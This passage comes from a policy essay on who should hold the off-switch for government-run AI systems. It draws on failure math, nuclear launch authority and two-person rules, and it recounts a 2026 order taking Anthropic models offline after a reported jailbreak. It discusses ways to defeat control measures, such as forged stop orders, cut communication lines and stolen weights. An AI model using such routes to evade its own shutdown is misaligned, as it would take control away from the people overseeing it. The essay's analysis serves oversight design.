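Engineers often represent this problem with a *beta factor*, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. If p = 0.1 and a tenth of failures strike all keyholders together, the shared cause alone makes everyone fail 1 percent of the time. The remaining, independent failures defeat one of three with probability 0.09³, or about 0.07 percent. One of three therefore fails about 1.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent if all failures were independent. Adding a hundred more keyholders could not bring the rate below 1 percent. The failure rate for two of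 three rises proportionally less, from 2.8 to about 3.3 percent, because it was already above 1 percent. Its wrongful stops, however, become about four times as common if a tenth of mistaken stop orders also have a shared cause, such as a forged warning that fools everybody.

A tenth may be too optimistic even for machines. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed beta factors of 11 to 20 percent, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had used 5 to 7 percent. The results varied considerably between installations. It is unclear how well findings about valves and gas detectors apply to officials, but keyholders who rely on one monitoring feed could easily share more than a tenth of their failures. Loyalty to the same leader would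 be another common cause.

The IEC formulas contain the same common-cause term for 1oo2 and 2oo3, so changing the threshold doesn't reduce it, but testing more often does. A hidden fault lasts until somebody tests the equipment, on average half the interval between tests, plus the repair time. An expired access card or a wrong phone number is a hidden fault, and monthly drills would find it much sooner than yearly ones.

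Extra keyholders can also introduce common causes of failure. Scott Sagan made this point about guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his illustration of an aircraft on which 40 percent of engine failures, such as those that start a fire, destroy all the other engines too. If each engine failed on one flight in ten, an unrealistically high rate, a second engine would cut the chance of losing the aircraft from 10 to 8.2 percent, but a third would raise it to 11.5 percent. Keyholders pose a similar risk if one compromised person can expose the others' credentials or send forged orders in their names.

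### Waiting for the slowest

The value of p depends on the deadline, because a keyholder who answers after an hour can't help against an attack that takes ten minutes. Suppose three keyholders receive an alert at the same moment and each takes 30 minutes on average to reply. Suppose also that a keyholder who hasn't yet replied is equally likely to do so in the next minute, however long the wait has been. On average, the first reply comes after 10 minutes, the second after 25 and the third after 55. Within the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for checking a serious alert, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of the three replies, a 69 percent chance that at least two do, and only a 25 percent chance that all three do.

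A chain of command is slower still, because the director starts only when the duty officer has finished. Three levels at 30 minutes each take an hour and a half. Sah and Stiglitz find that hierarchies cause the longest delays and committees the shortest, because committee members all review a project at the same time. Their polyarchy falls in between, since a second unit sees a project only after the first has rejected it. A government that lets any one keyholder stop the system should therefore alert all of them at once.

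### One master switch or five separate ones

Suppose a state runs five frontier systems, each with its own two-of-three switch and its own keyholders, and needs to stop all five. Each switch fails 2.8 percent of the time. The chance that all five work is 0.972⁵, or about 87 percent, which leaves about a 13 percent chance that at least one system keeps running. A single two-of-three master switch for all five fails only 2.8 percent of the time, but when it fails, all five keep running. With separate switches, all five keep running less than once in fifty million emergencies, if the failures are independent.

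On average, a master switch and separate switches leave the same number of systems on, so the choice depends on how harm grows with that number. If one surviving system can do nearly as much damage as five, perhaps because it can restart the others, the master switch is better. If harm is proportional to the number of systems left on, the master switch brings rarer but larger disasters. It also makes wrongful stops larger, since one mistaken order could cut off every service that depends on any of the five. Separate switches let keyholders stop one misbehaving system and leave the other four running.

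A state could have both a master switch and a separate switch for each system. With independent sets of keyholders, a system would stay on only if the master switch and its own switch both failed, and the chance of at least one of the five systems staying on would fall to about 0.4 percent. However, each system would be wrongly stopped roughly twice as often, and an intruder would have one more switch to attack. Much of the benefit disappears if the same three people hold every key, because they would tend to make the same mistake about all five systems, and the separate switches would then work much like a master switch.

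### Keyholders who know about one another

Unlike sensors, people may become less careful when they have backups, because they expect others to take up the slack. Sagan calls this social shirking. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short theoretical paper, similarly finds that free-riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable.

The amount of shirking that would undo the benefit of extra keyholders depends on the rule. If any one of three keyholders can shut the system down, each person's miss rate would have to rise from 10 to about 46 percent before the three did worse at stopping a dangerous system than one careful keyholder. If two of the three must agree, that advantage is gone when each person's miss rate reaches 20 percent.

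In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Nobody had good measurements of this effect when Bunn replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). Bunn changed only the form of the assumption, so that each new guard multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, and total effectiveness no longer collapsed. With a factor of 0.95, it rose to nearly 100 percent and stayed there far beyond the sizes plotted. In Ghaffarzadegan's later simulation, *How a System Backfires*, infiltration by insiders made extra guards backfire, and shirking made this worse. But the simulation assumes Sagan's mechanisms, so it cannot show how strong they are in real organisations.

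Keyholders also talk to each other, whereas Sah and Stiglitz assume that each member passes on only a yes or a no. Talking can help a great deal if one keyholder has seen a log that the others haven't. It can also make everyone follow whoever speaks first. In the extreme case, where the three always vote alike, a two-of-three rule has the same error rates as a single keyholder, 10 percent and 1 percent.

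Advice meant to reduce one error can increase the other. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people who can each act alone demand stronger evidence as their number grows. Keyholders who followed this advice under a one-of-n rule would order fewer wrongful stops but miss more emergencies. Past mistakes also change behaviour. Ye warns that frequent false shutdowns make operators distrust a safety system, and they may then bypass it. Each false shutdown also requires a restart, which creates more opportunities for human error. A one-of-three rule that looks very safe in the table could therefore become less safe after its third wrongful stop in a year.

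People may also take greater risks because they trust the backup. Sagan explains the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. Managers who doubted that a rubber seal would work in the cold approved the launch after an official reminded them that a second seal was behind it, but the cold disabled both. Other accounts put more weight on production pressure or on NASA's habits of judging risk. Officials could make a similar mistake by giving an AI system wider access to military networks because five people could switch it off.

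Bunn suggested measuring guards' performance in mock break-ins designed by teams independent of the guards. A government could use similar drills to make its own estimates of p and q, as long as some drills simulated false alarms and others simulated situations that called for a real stop. The estimates would probably be too optimistic, because people are less likely to shirk when they know they are being tested.

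## One official decides

In the simplest arrangement, one official holds the off-switch, perhaps the head of government or a minister. When that official orders a stop, the staff carry it out, and nobody else has to agree.

Governments have good reasons to favor giving the off-switch to one official. That official can act without waiting for a second person's reply or arguing with a colleague who doubts the alarm. Everyone knows who is responsible if the stop comes too late or turns out to be a mistake, so the official can't assume that somebody else will act. If the official is elected, voters can also remove them for deciding badly, which they can't do with a panel of engineers.

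The drawback is that nobody else can make up for the official's lapses. A head of government is also far removed from the system, so a warning may have to pass up the chain of command before it reaches the one person who can act on it.

### The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons

In the United States, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) attributes this authority to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Military advisers may give their views, but they must then transmit and carry out the order. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* adds that the president doesn't have to consult anyone, including Congress.

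The president would probably seek advice first. If warning systems detected an attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the defence secretary and other senior officials. Before a planned strike, the president would talk to the defence secretary, the head of Strategic Command and the commanders for the region concerned (Whitlark 2019, *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*). An aide always nearby carries the "football", a briefcase with a book of attack options. The president carries the "biscuit", a card with a code that changes periodically. To give the order, the president calls the Pentagon's command centre and reads out the code (Gronlund 2018), which proves who is calling but not whether the order is wise. The Pentagon verifies the order and sends it to the launch crews, who work under a two-person rule.

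Letting one person decide how to respond to a nuclear attack requires a lot of equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on nuclear communications cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, which have to work during and after an attack. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, and detecting and confirming it would take part of that time, so the president might have only a few minutes to decide. The president may also wait until after the attack and retaliate with the forces that survive.

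President Truman adopted sole authority over nuclear weapons at the end of the Second World War, partly to limit what his generals could do. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* still lists keeping the decision out of military hands as an advantage. A government could give a minister the off-switch for a similar reason, if it feared that an intelligence agency would never willingly turn off its own system.

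Officers must obey legal orders but can refuse illegal ones. Under the law of armed conflict, an attack must be necessary and proportionate and must distinguish military targets from civilians. Military lawyers work on the strike plans in advance, so a crew would probably have little reason to think that a planned strike was unlawful. Nobody has a clear right to refuse an order that is authentic and looks legal but makes no sense. In 1974, when President Nixon's state of mind worried those around him, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told the military chiefs to check any emergency order with him or the secretary of state before acting on it. Whitlark calls the legal authority for such interventions questionable, and it is unclear what the officers would have done if Nixon had ordered an attack.

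If the president dies, the vice president takes over, and the speaker of the House is next in line. The 25th Amendment also lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet take power from a president who can't do the job. Whitlark considers this the proper remedy for a president who becomes dangerous, but assembling a cabinet majority would take much longer than ordering a launch. Other countries have what War on the Rocks calls "devolution" procedures, which automatically pass launch authority to another person if the leader is incapacitated.

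Britain prepares for the loss of its leader with handwritten letters. A new prime minister writes one to the commander of each of the country's four nuclear-missile submarines, who keeps it locked in a safe. The commander opens this *letter of last resort* only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The contents are secret, but the options reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, using the commander's own judgement and joining an ally's forces. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

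An off-switch probably needs something like Britain's letters of last resort more than a nuclear arsenal does, because an AI system normally keeps running if nobody is left to order a stop, while missiles stay where they are without a launch order. A minister could leave a standing instruction for the data centre's staff to halt the system if they lose contact with the government for, say, six hours. Britain keeps its letters secret because an enemy's uncertainty helps to deter an attack. A stop instruction needs less secrecy, and staff could practise carrying it out. But an attacker could trigger a wrongful stop by cutting the communication lines.

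### Adding other officials to a launch order

In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017) propose that two other officials certify any order from the US president to use nuclear weapons first. The defence secretary would certify that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general that it was legal. Neither certification would be needed if the country were already under attack. The proposal is meant to guard against both a rash president and officers who might disobey a justified order because they doubted it. Officers who had both certifications could obey with more confidence, and they would have a legal reason to refuse if either was missing. The certifications would also help catch a false order from a hacker or a rogue aide.

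Either official could delegate the task, which matters if that official is unavailable. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin went into hospital in January 2024, and the White House found out days later. The Chatter podcast episode *Nuclear Launch Authority in Myth and Reality, with Hans Kristensen* discussed the questions this raised about the defence secretary's role in a nuclear strike. Under the present rules Austin's absence could not have blocked a launch, but it could have if his signature had been required and he had no deputy authorised to sign for him.

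A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu goes further and would forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the use of nuclear weapons. The bill had 82 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate when they reintroduced it in 2019. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, it lacked the necessary bipartisan support in 2017, and Dumbacher thinks such legislation is still unlikely to advance. Other proposals include requiring the vice president and the speaker to agree, or requiring the president to consult advisers without having to follow their advice.

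Whitlark opposes both the bill and the certificates. Nuclear weapons deter an enemy only if the enemy believes that they will always work when the president wants them to and never otherwise. Each additional approval weakens the belief that they will always work, since an enemy might expect Congress to argue until it was too late. Getting two officials to sign would be quicker, but Whitlark thinks even that delay is unwise. Whitlark would rather have the officials consult Congress in peacetime and have leaders rehearse the decision.

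This is a strong objection to involving 535 members of Congress, but a weaker one to Betts and Waxman's proposal, which exempts the one case in which a delay of minutes clearly matters. The remaining worry is that allies who rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first would trust it less if two more people had to sign.

### From launching to stopping

Sole authority over nuclear weapons combines two rules: the president's order is enough for a launch, and nobody may launch without it. The need for speed supports only the first rule. A minister who can stop an AI system without anyone's approval can act quickly even if a duty officer can stop it too. The second rule exists because nobody could reverse an unauthorised launch, whereas staff can usually restart an AI system after an unauthorised halt. A government that applied both rules to AI would create a single point of failure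 for little benefit, except perhaps where a halt in the middle of a battle would itself cost lives.

Betts and Waxman's certificates would suit a restart better than a shutdown, because a restart can be as hard to undo as a launch. One official could confirm that the restart order was genuine, and another that investigators had found and fixed the fault. Whitlark's objection about lost time would matter less, at least for a system with a working fallback.

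The nuclear case is weaker evidence of how well one person decides. The procedures are well known, but no president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so little is known about how well presidents decide under them. A president would also have warning systems designed for that one decision. A minister told that a model was misbehaving would depend on much less reliable monitoring and on the people who run the model.

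### The order of 12 June 2026

One official has already cut off users around the world from frontier models by sending a letter. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for cyber defence. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told the company it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

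The order came after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

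The two sides disagree about how much time Anthropic had. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Jassy's warning.

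#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs an export licence. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but they don't have to approve is-informed letters.

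The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on products that might reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied them to every foreign person worldwide, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

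It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The export-control bureau had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and a bill to bring remote access under the law was still before Congress. The government could reply that a rival can use a model's answers to train a copy of it. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States doesn't cover a program's machine-readable code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

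Lawyers differed on how serious these problems were. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. He wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

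#### From a rule about foreigners to a worldwide cut-off

Lutnick's letter did not restrict American users, but US export law can treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the company blocked everyone. Officials had telephoned that afternoon to demand a complete withdrawal, so Lutnick may not have needed a broader order.

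#### The disputed evidence

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown a jailbreak that made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the fault or to withdraw the model. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House had the NSA check the finding, and the agency concluded that someone could remove the safeguards. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

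On the day of the order, Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later tested the Amazon findings on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had written code to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

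Moussouris, a security specialist, read the Amazon report and sided with the company. More than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the order. But Moussouris got the report from Anthropic and says she is the only outside expert who has read it, as Techzine noted. There is therefore less independent evidence than the number of signatures suggests.

One side's main claim is that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, and the other's is that what they obtained was available from other models. Both can be true, in which case the dispute was about whether such a bypass justified a stop. The government had no published standard for deciding that.

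#### Who was harmed

Cyber defenders, allied governments and companies abroad lost a tool for finding and repairing faults in their own software. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, and Rozenshtein pointed out that such a rule could shut out the researchers needed to fix the problem. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quoted a warning about European and British hospitals, energy providers and banks. Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA expects allies to remember that Washington can cut off their access without notice. Many of these were warnings, and the cut-off ended before the worst of them could come true. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

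#### The restart

Lutnick also decided when access could resume. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, but kept the controls on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

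By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Some of this built on existing cooperation, but an official who can both stop a model and let it restart is in a strong position to ask for more. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* observes that lifting the order did not remove the threat to later models.

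#### What carries over to a state-run system

The June order cut off users but did not halt the models. The weights stayed in place, and Anthropic's American staff could still lawfully use them. The order was suited to preventing misuse by outsiders, but not to stopping a model that acts on its own.

A minister in charge of a state-run system could halt it without export law or a company's cooperation. Much of 12 June was spent arguing with Anthropic, whereas a minister who could instruct the staff directly might get a halt within minutes. But there would be less scrutiny. Anthropic published its objections the same day, a customer went to court, and members of Congress questioned Kessler in public. It is unclear how much this pressure shortened the cut-off, but there would be little of it if the system were classified and hardly anyone knew about it.

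An official's incentives would also be different with a state-run system. Lutnick was stopping a private company's product, and the administration already distrusted that company. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. Whether hostility to the company affected the decision is a question about misuse of the switch. The episode is good evidence that one official can act fast, but it gives little reason to think an official would switch off a system the government itself relied on.

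William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that too little control lets dangerous technology reach adversaries, while too much weakens American firms and drives buyers to foreign alternatives. He sees no clear way to avoid both errors. The equivalent errors with an off-switch would be failing to stop a system that should be stopped and stopping one that should not.

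### Executive switches in Europe, California and Britain

The European Union's AI Act gives a comparable power to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This process is slower than Lutnick's letter and gives the company a better chance to answer. However, it concerns the European market, so a model could keep running elsewhere. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would probably cover many of the most dangerous state-run systems.

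California is at an earlier stage. *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* (Chen, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order in September 2026 calling for a panel of experts to develop new safety measures. That is still some way from giving the governor a switch. Federal agencies run most of the American government's classified AI work, and a state governor would have great difficulty stopping them.

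The British government turned the idea down the same month. Hale (2026), in *UK government rejects calls for an AI 'kill switch'*, reports the main objection, that Britain would still "be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". This objection is serious for a country that mostly uses other countries' models, because an order from London can't halt a data centre in Virginia. It is much weaker for a government that runs a system on its own soil.

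### Who, what and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, think the lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The June order supports them on each point. Jassy took his warning to the treasury secretary, but the commerce secretary signed the letter. A restriction on foreigners cut off Americans too. The two sides never agreed on how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify the order.

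The campaign group ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues the opposite. A regulator might learn of an emergency that requires several companies to shut down at once, and it currently has no way to make them do so. The June order can also support this view, since Lutnick had to stretch an export law because Congress had not given him one about AI. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

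For a state-run system, the law could fairly easily name the official, a deputy and the systems they may stop, and say whether a stop means cutting off users or halting the computers. It is much harder to define in advance when a stop is justified. A precise list of triggers will miss behaviour that nobody foresaw, while a phrase like "unacceptable risk" leaves the decision to the official's judgement.

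One way round this is to let the official stop the system on suspicion, but require written reasons within a day or two and other people's agreement before a restart. That would limit the damage from a hasty stop. But if the official saw the danger and chose to leave the system running, somebody else would need the power to stop it.

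## The two-person rule

Nuclear forces let almost nobody below the leader who gives the order act alone. Missile crews turn their keys in pairs, and the same rule covers technicians who service a warhead and guards at a silo whose alarms have stopped sending signals. Much of the American version is public, so it is a good case for testing what a second person adds.

### Who counts as a second person

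The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Merely being in the room isn't enough, because each person must understand the safety and security requirements and be able to notice if the other does something wrong.

Under a U.S. Air Force instruction (2020), each member of the pair must have passed a reliability screening, finished the training and been assigned to that particular task. Each must step in immediately if the other makes a mistake or does something unauthorised. Two people who hold only interim certificates can't form a pair, and a guard at the entrance can't pair up with someone inside. An unqualified visitor needs an escort of two qualified people who would recognise a wrong action.

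The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars anyone with access to information about bypassing a weapon's safeguards from serving in a pair that could reach a weapon. This is probably because such an expert could do things that an ordinary partner wouldn't recognise.

This would be a demanding standard for a data centre, because a state would need at least two people on every shift who could read a command and predict its effects. A colleague who approves an engineer's command without understanding it hasn't checked it. Excluding the experts who know how to defeat the safeguards would be harder still, since they may be the only ones who understand the system well enough to check commands.

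### A check on the insider

The Air Force wants the rule to "minimize and detect" opportunities for one person to do something wrong. That covers honest mistakes and sabotage, but not a bad order from the top. Under the 2024 instruction, a detonation is unauthorised if the president has not approved it. Both officers in a missile crew must check that an order is genuine before acting on it, but nobody asks them to judge whether it is wise.

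The Air Force selects crews with this in mind. Wiese writes in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, that the reliability programme weeds out both people who might launch without an order and people "who would be less likely to turn keys when ordered".

A two-person rule at a state-run AI system would have the same limit. It could stop a technician from selling the weights or switching off the monitoring. But if a minister ordered two loyal engineers to use the system against the opposition, they could confirm that the order was real and then carry it out together.

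Pairs also break rules together. In 2013 the Air Force punished both officers in each of two missile crews over a blast door left open when both should have been awake, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*. The missiles remained secure. Two people who share long, dull shifts can easily come to agree that a rule doesn't matter, and then each one's presence reassures the other.

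### The submarine B-59

The most famous case of a second officer's disagreement comes from the Soviet navy. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, to surface. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and the air was hot and foul. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Savitsky then consulted the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, and decided to surface.

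The record is much less clear than the popular version, in which all three officers had to consent and only Arkhipov refused. Orlov's account, which became widely known only in 2002, describes the captain, Savitsky, calming down after talking to his colleagues, with no formal vote. Other veterans of the operation doubted that Savitsky had come close to firing. The submarine captains also remembered their instructions about the nuclear torpedoes differently, so it is uncertain whether Savitsky formally needed Arkhipov's agreement. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov described a dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and opened fire nearby.

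If Orlov was broadly right, Arkhipov's equal rank with Savitsky and his senior post in the brigade probably mattered. A junior officer might have found it harder to disagree. One disputed case can't prove much, but it suggests that a second keyholder shouldn't depend on the first for promotion.

### Coded locks

A *permissive action link* is a coded lock in a nuclear weapon. Until someone enters the right code, the circuits that prepare the weapon to detonate don't work. The Department of Defense's 2014 manual claims only that these locks "delay" unauthorised people and make authorised use easier. Some weapons can also disable critical parts of themselves when they detect tampering. Land-based missiles have a related lock on the missile system, which must receive a code before launch.

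If the code arrives only with the launch order, the crew can't launch without help from higher command. The lock effectively adds a keyholder in another location, but only if the code is secret.

Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, maintained that until 1977 the code for unlocking the missiles was eight zeros, which every crew knew. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. In reply, Blair cited the Air Force's technical manuals. Under the 1973 edition, crews were to keep the code switches at 00000000 in normal conditions, and their launch checklist had no step for entering a different code. That step appears in the March 1978 edition. A declassified official history also describes a project to remove the code from the launch centres, so the evidence seems to favour Blair.

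The Air Force made the change partly to save money. It wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, and it decided to let one officer nap while the other stayed awake. That weakened the two-person rule, so the Air Force needed a technical substitute. Blair added that crews had already been sleeping on duty for years.

An AI system could have the same weakness. A restart procedure that requires two passwords protects very little if both are in the staff handbook, and an inspector who only checked that the login screen required them would miss the problem.

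### How missile crews vote

A Minuteman squadron has 50 missiles and five underground launch centres, each of which can monitor and command any of the 50. Two officers in a centre turn their switches at the same time to send one *launch vote*. At a centre described in the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, the switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both. A missile normally needs a second vote, from another centre or an airborne command post. When two centres vote, a launch takes four people in two places, plus the unlock code.

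If one crew votes alone to launch a missile, other crews can block it. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) require at least two centres to be able to monitor each missile and *inhibit* it, which means cancelling a launch command. A crew that sees a launch command but has no authenticated order must start to inhibit it at once. To give the crew time to do this, the missile waits after a single vote, for at least 30 minutes on most of the systems covered and six hours on one.

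| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Two crews vote, and the missile has its unlock code | It launches. |
| One crew votes and another cancels | It stays in the silo. |
| One crew votes and nobody cancels | It launches after the delay, if it has its unlock code. |
| Only one centre can still monitor and inhibit the missile | That centre normally keeps the code for inhibiting and gives up its launch codes, or staff make the missile safe by hand. |
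| The missile can't respond to a cancellation | Staff lock it in a safe position by hand, unless it has already shut itself down. |

The third row presumably exists so that one surviving centre could still fire after an attack destroyed the others. In peacetime, the fourth row limits the danger because the last centre in contact can usually stop a launch but not start one.

So a crew acting alone can halt a launch more easily than it can start one. But according to Wiese, several centres can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. The override doesn't depend on the crews' motives, so two rogue crews with the unlock code could probably override a third in the same way.

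The power to cancel also depends on a working connection. On 23 October 2010, an underground cable system in Wyoming malfunctioned and cut off 50 missiles from their crews for 45 minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) quoted officials who said that an accidental launch was impossible and that they had no sign of hacking. In Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*, Blair replied that the crews could no longer detect and cancel an illicit command, and that the missiles would have waited only about 30 minutes before carrying one out. Security teams could have locked each missile by hand, but not all 50 in that time.

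Blair called this a remote, worst-case scenario, and an intruder would also have needed the unlock codes. Even so, the scenario shows the danger of treating silence as consent. If a minister could restart an AI system whenever nobody objected within half an hour, cutting the objectors' phone lines would be enough to prevent any objection.

### The always/never problem

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders it and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the *always/never problem*. A measure that helps with one half often hurts the other. For example, an extra lock makes unauthorised use less likely, but it could also fail when a valid order comes. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) lists both unauthorised use and "denial of authorized use" as dangers.

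For an AI system, the two demands would be that it always stops when a keyholder properly orders it to and never runs without permission. A missile does its harm in a single launch, but an AI system can do harm for as long as it runs, so its safe state is usually off. When off is the safe state, the two demands hardly conflict, since a lost key, a broken cable or an absent colleague can leave the system off. Nuclear planners don't have that option, because they want missiles to work even after an attack has destroyed much of the network.

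The conflict returns when people depend on the AI system, as an air defence command or a hospital might. The system must then never stop without good reason. An enemy who can't destroy the command's radars may try to trigger the off-switch instead. Having a fallback for when the system is off reduces the conflict.

For each use, it helps to ask how long people can manage without the system. In peacetime, crews can readily cancel a launch command because delaying a missile by an hour harms nobody. An hour without a research model is also tolerable, but an hour without air defence during a raid may not be.

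### Which acts should need two people

#### Stopping

One person should usually be able to stop an AI system alone. The nuclear two-person rule also allows this, since either member of a pair must halt an unauthorised act without waiting for the other to agree. Requiring two people to agree on a stop would also nearly double the failures to stop, under the error rates assumed earlier. The second person can review the halt afterwards.

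The exception is a complete shutdown that could kill people. In that case, one duty officer could still immediately cut the model's internet access or block its riskiest functions, but a second person would help decide whether to shut down the rest. Deleting the weights should always require two people.

#### Restarting

The case for requiring two people to approve a restart is strong, because a restart is more like a launch than a halt is. The two should come from different teams, as the two launch votes come from different crews. If only one keyholder can be reached, that person should be able to stop the system but not restart it, like the last launch centre in contact.

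The missile rules also suggest that, before anyone restarts the system, at least two places should be able to monitor it and stop it again. If that ability is lost later, staff should switch the system off, just as missile crews lock a missile that can't respond to a cancellation.

All this makes restarts slower. Missiles can also be slow to restore. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015) points out that turning a key in the silo isolates a missile from launch signals, but that returning the whole fleet to alert could take up to two days. Both restart keyholders need deputies so that such delays don't discourage people from stopping a system. Wartime may justify an exception for a defensive system, much as the Air Force lets a lone centre keep its launch codes at certain levels of readiness.

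#### Copying the weights

Copying the weights probably needs two people more than any other act on this list, because the rule guards against a lone insider and none of the state's off-switches would work on a stolen copy. The Air Force forbids any one person to hold a combination of codes that would reveal how to launch, and two people must control any device with live code data until someone erases or replaces the data. The Air Force can change a leaked code, but a state can't change weights that someone has already stolen.

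Operators copy weights routinely, for instance when they add servers, so two people who had to approve every transfer would soon approve them without looking. It would make more sense for them to approve each destination, with software that blocks transfers to anywhere else. The second person also has to understand what is being sent, because someone who only watches a progress bar can confirm at most that a transfer took place.

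#### Widening permissions

Giving a model internet access, letting it run code on other agencies' computers or removing a limit on its spending can matter as much as a restart, because the model can then do things that nobody approved when it was switched on.

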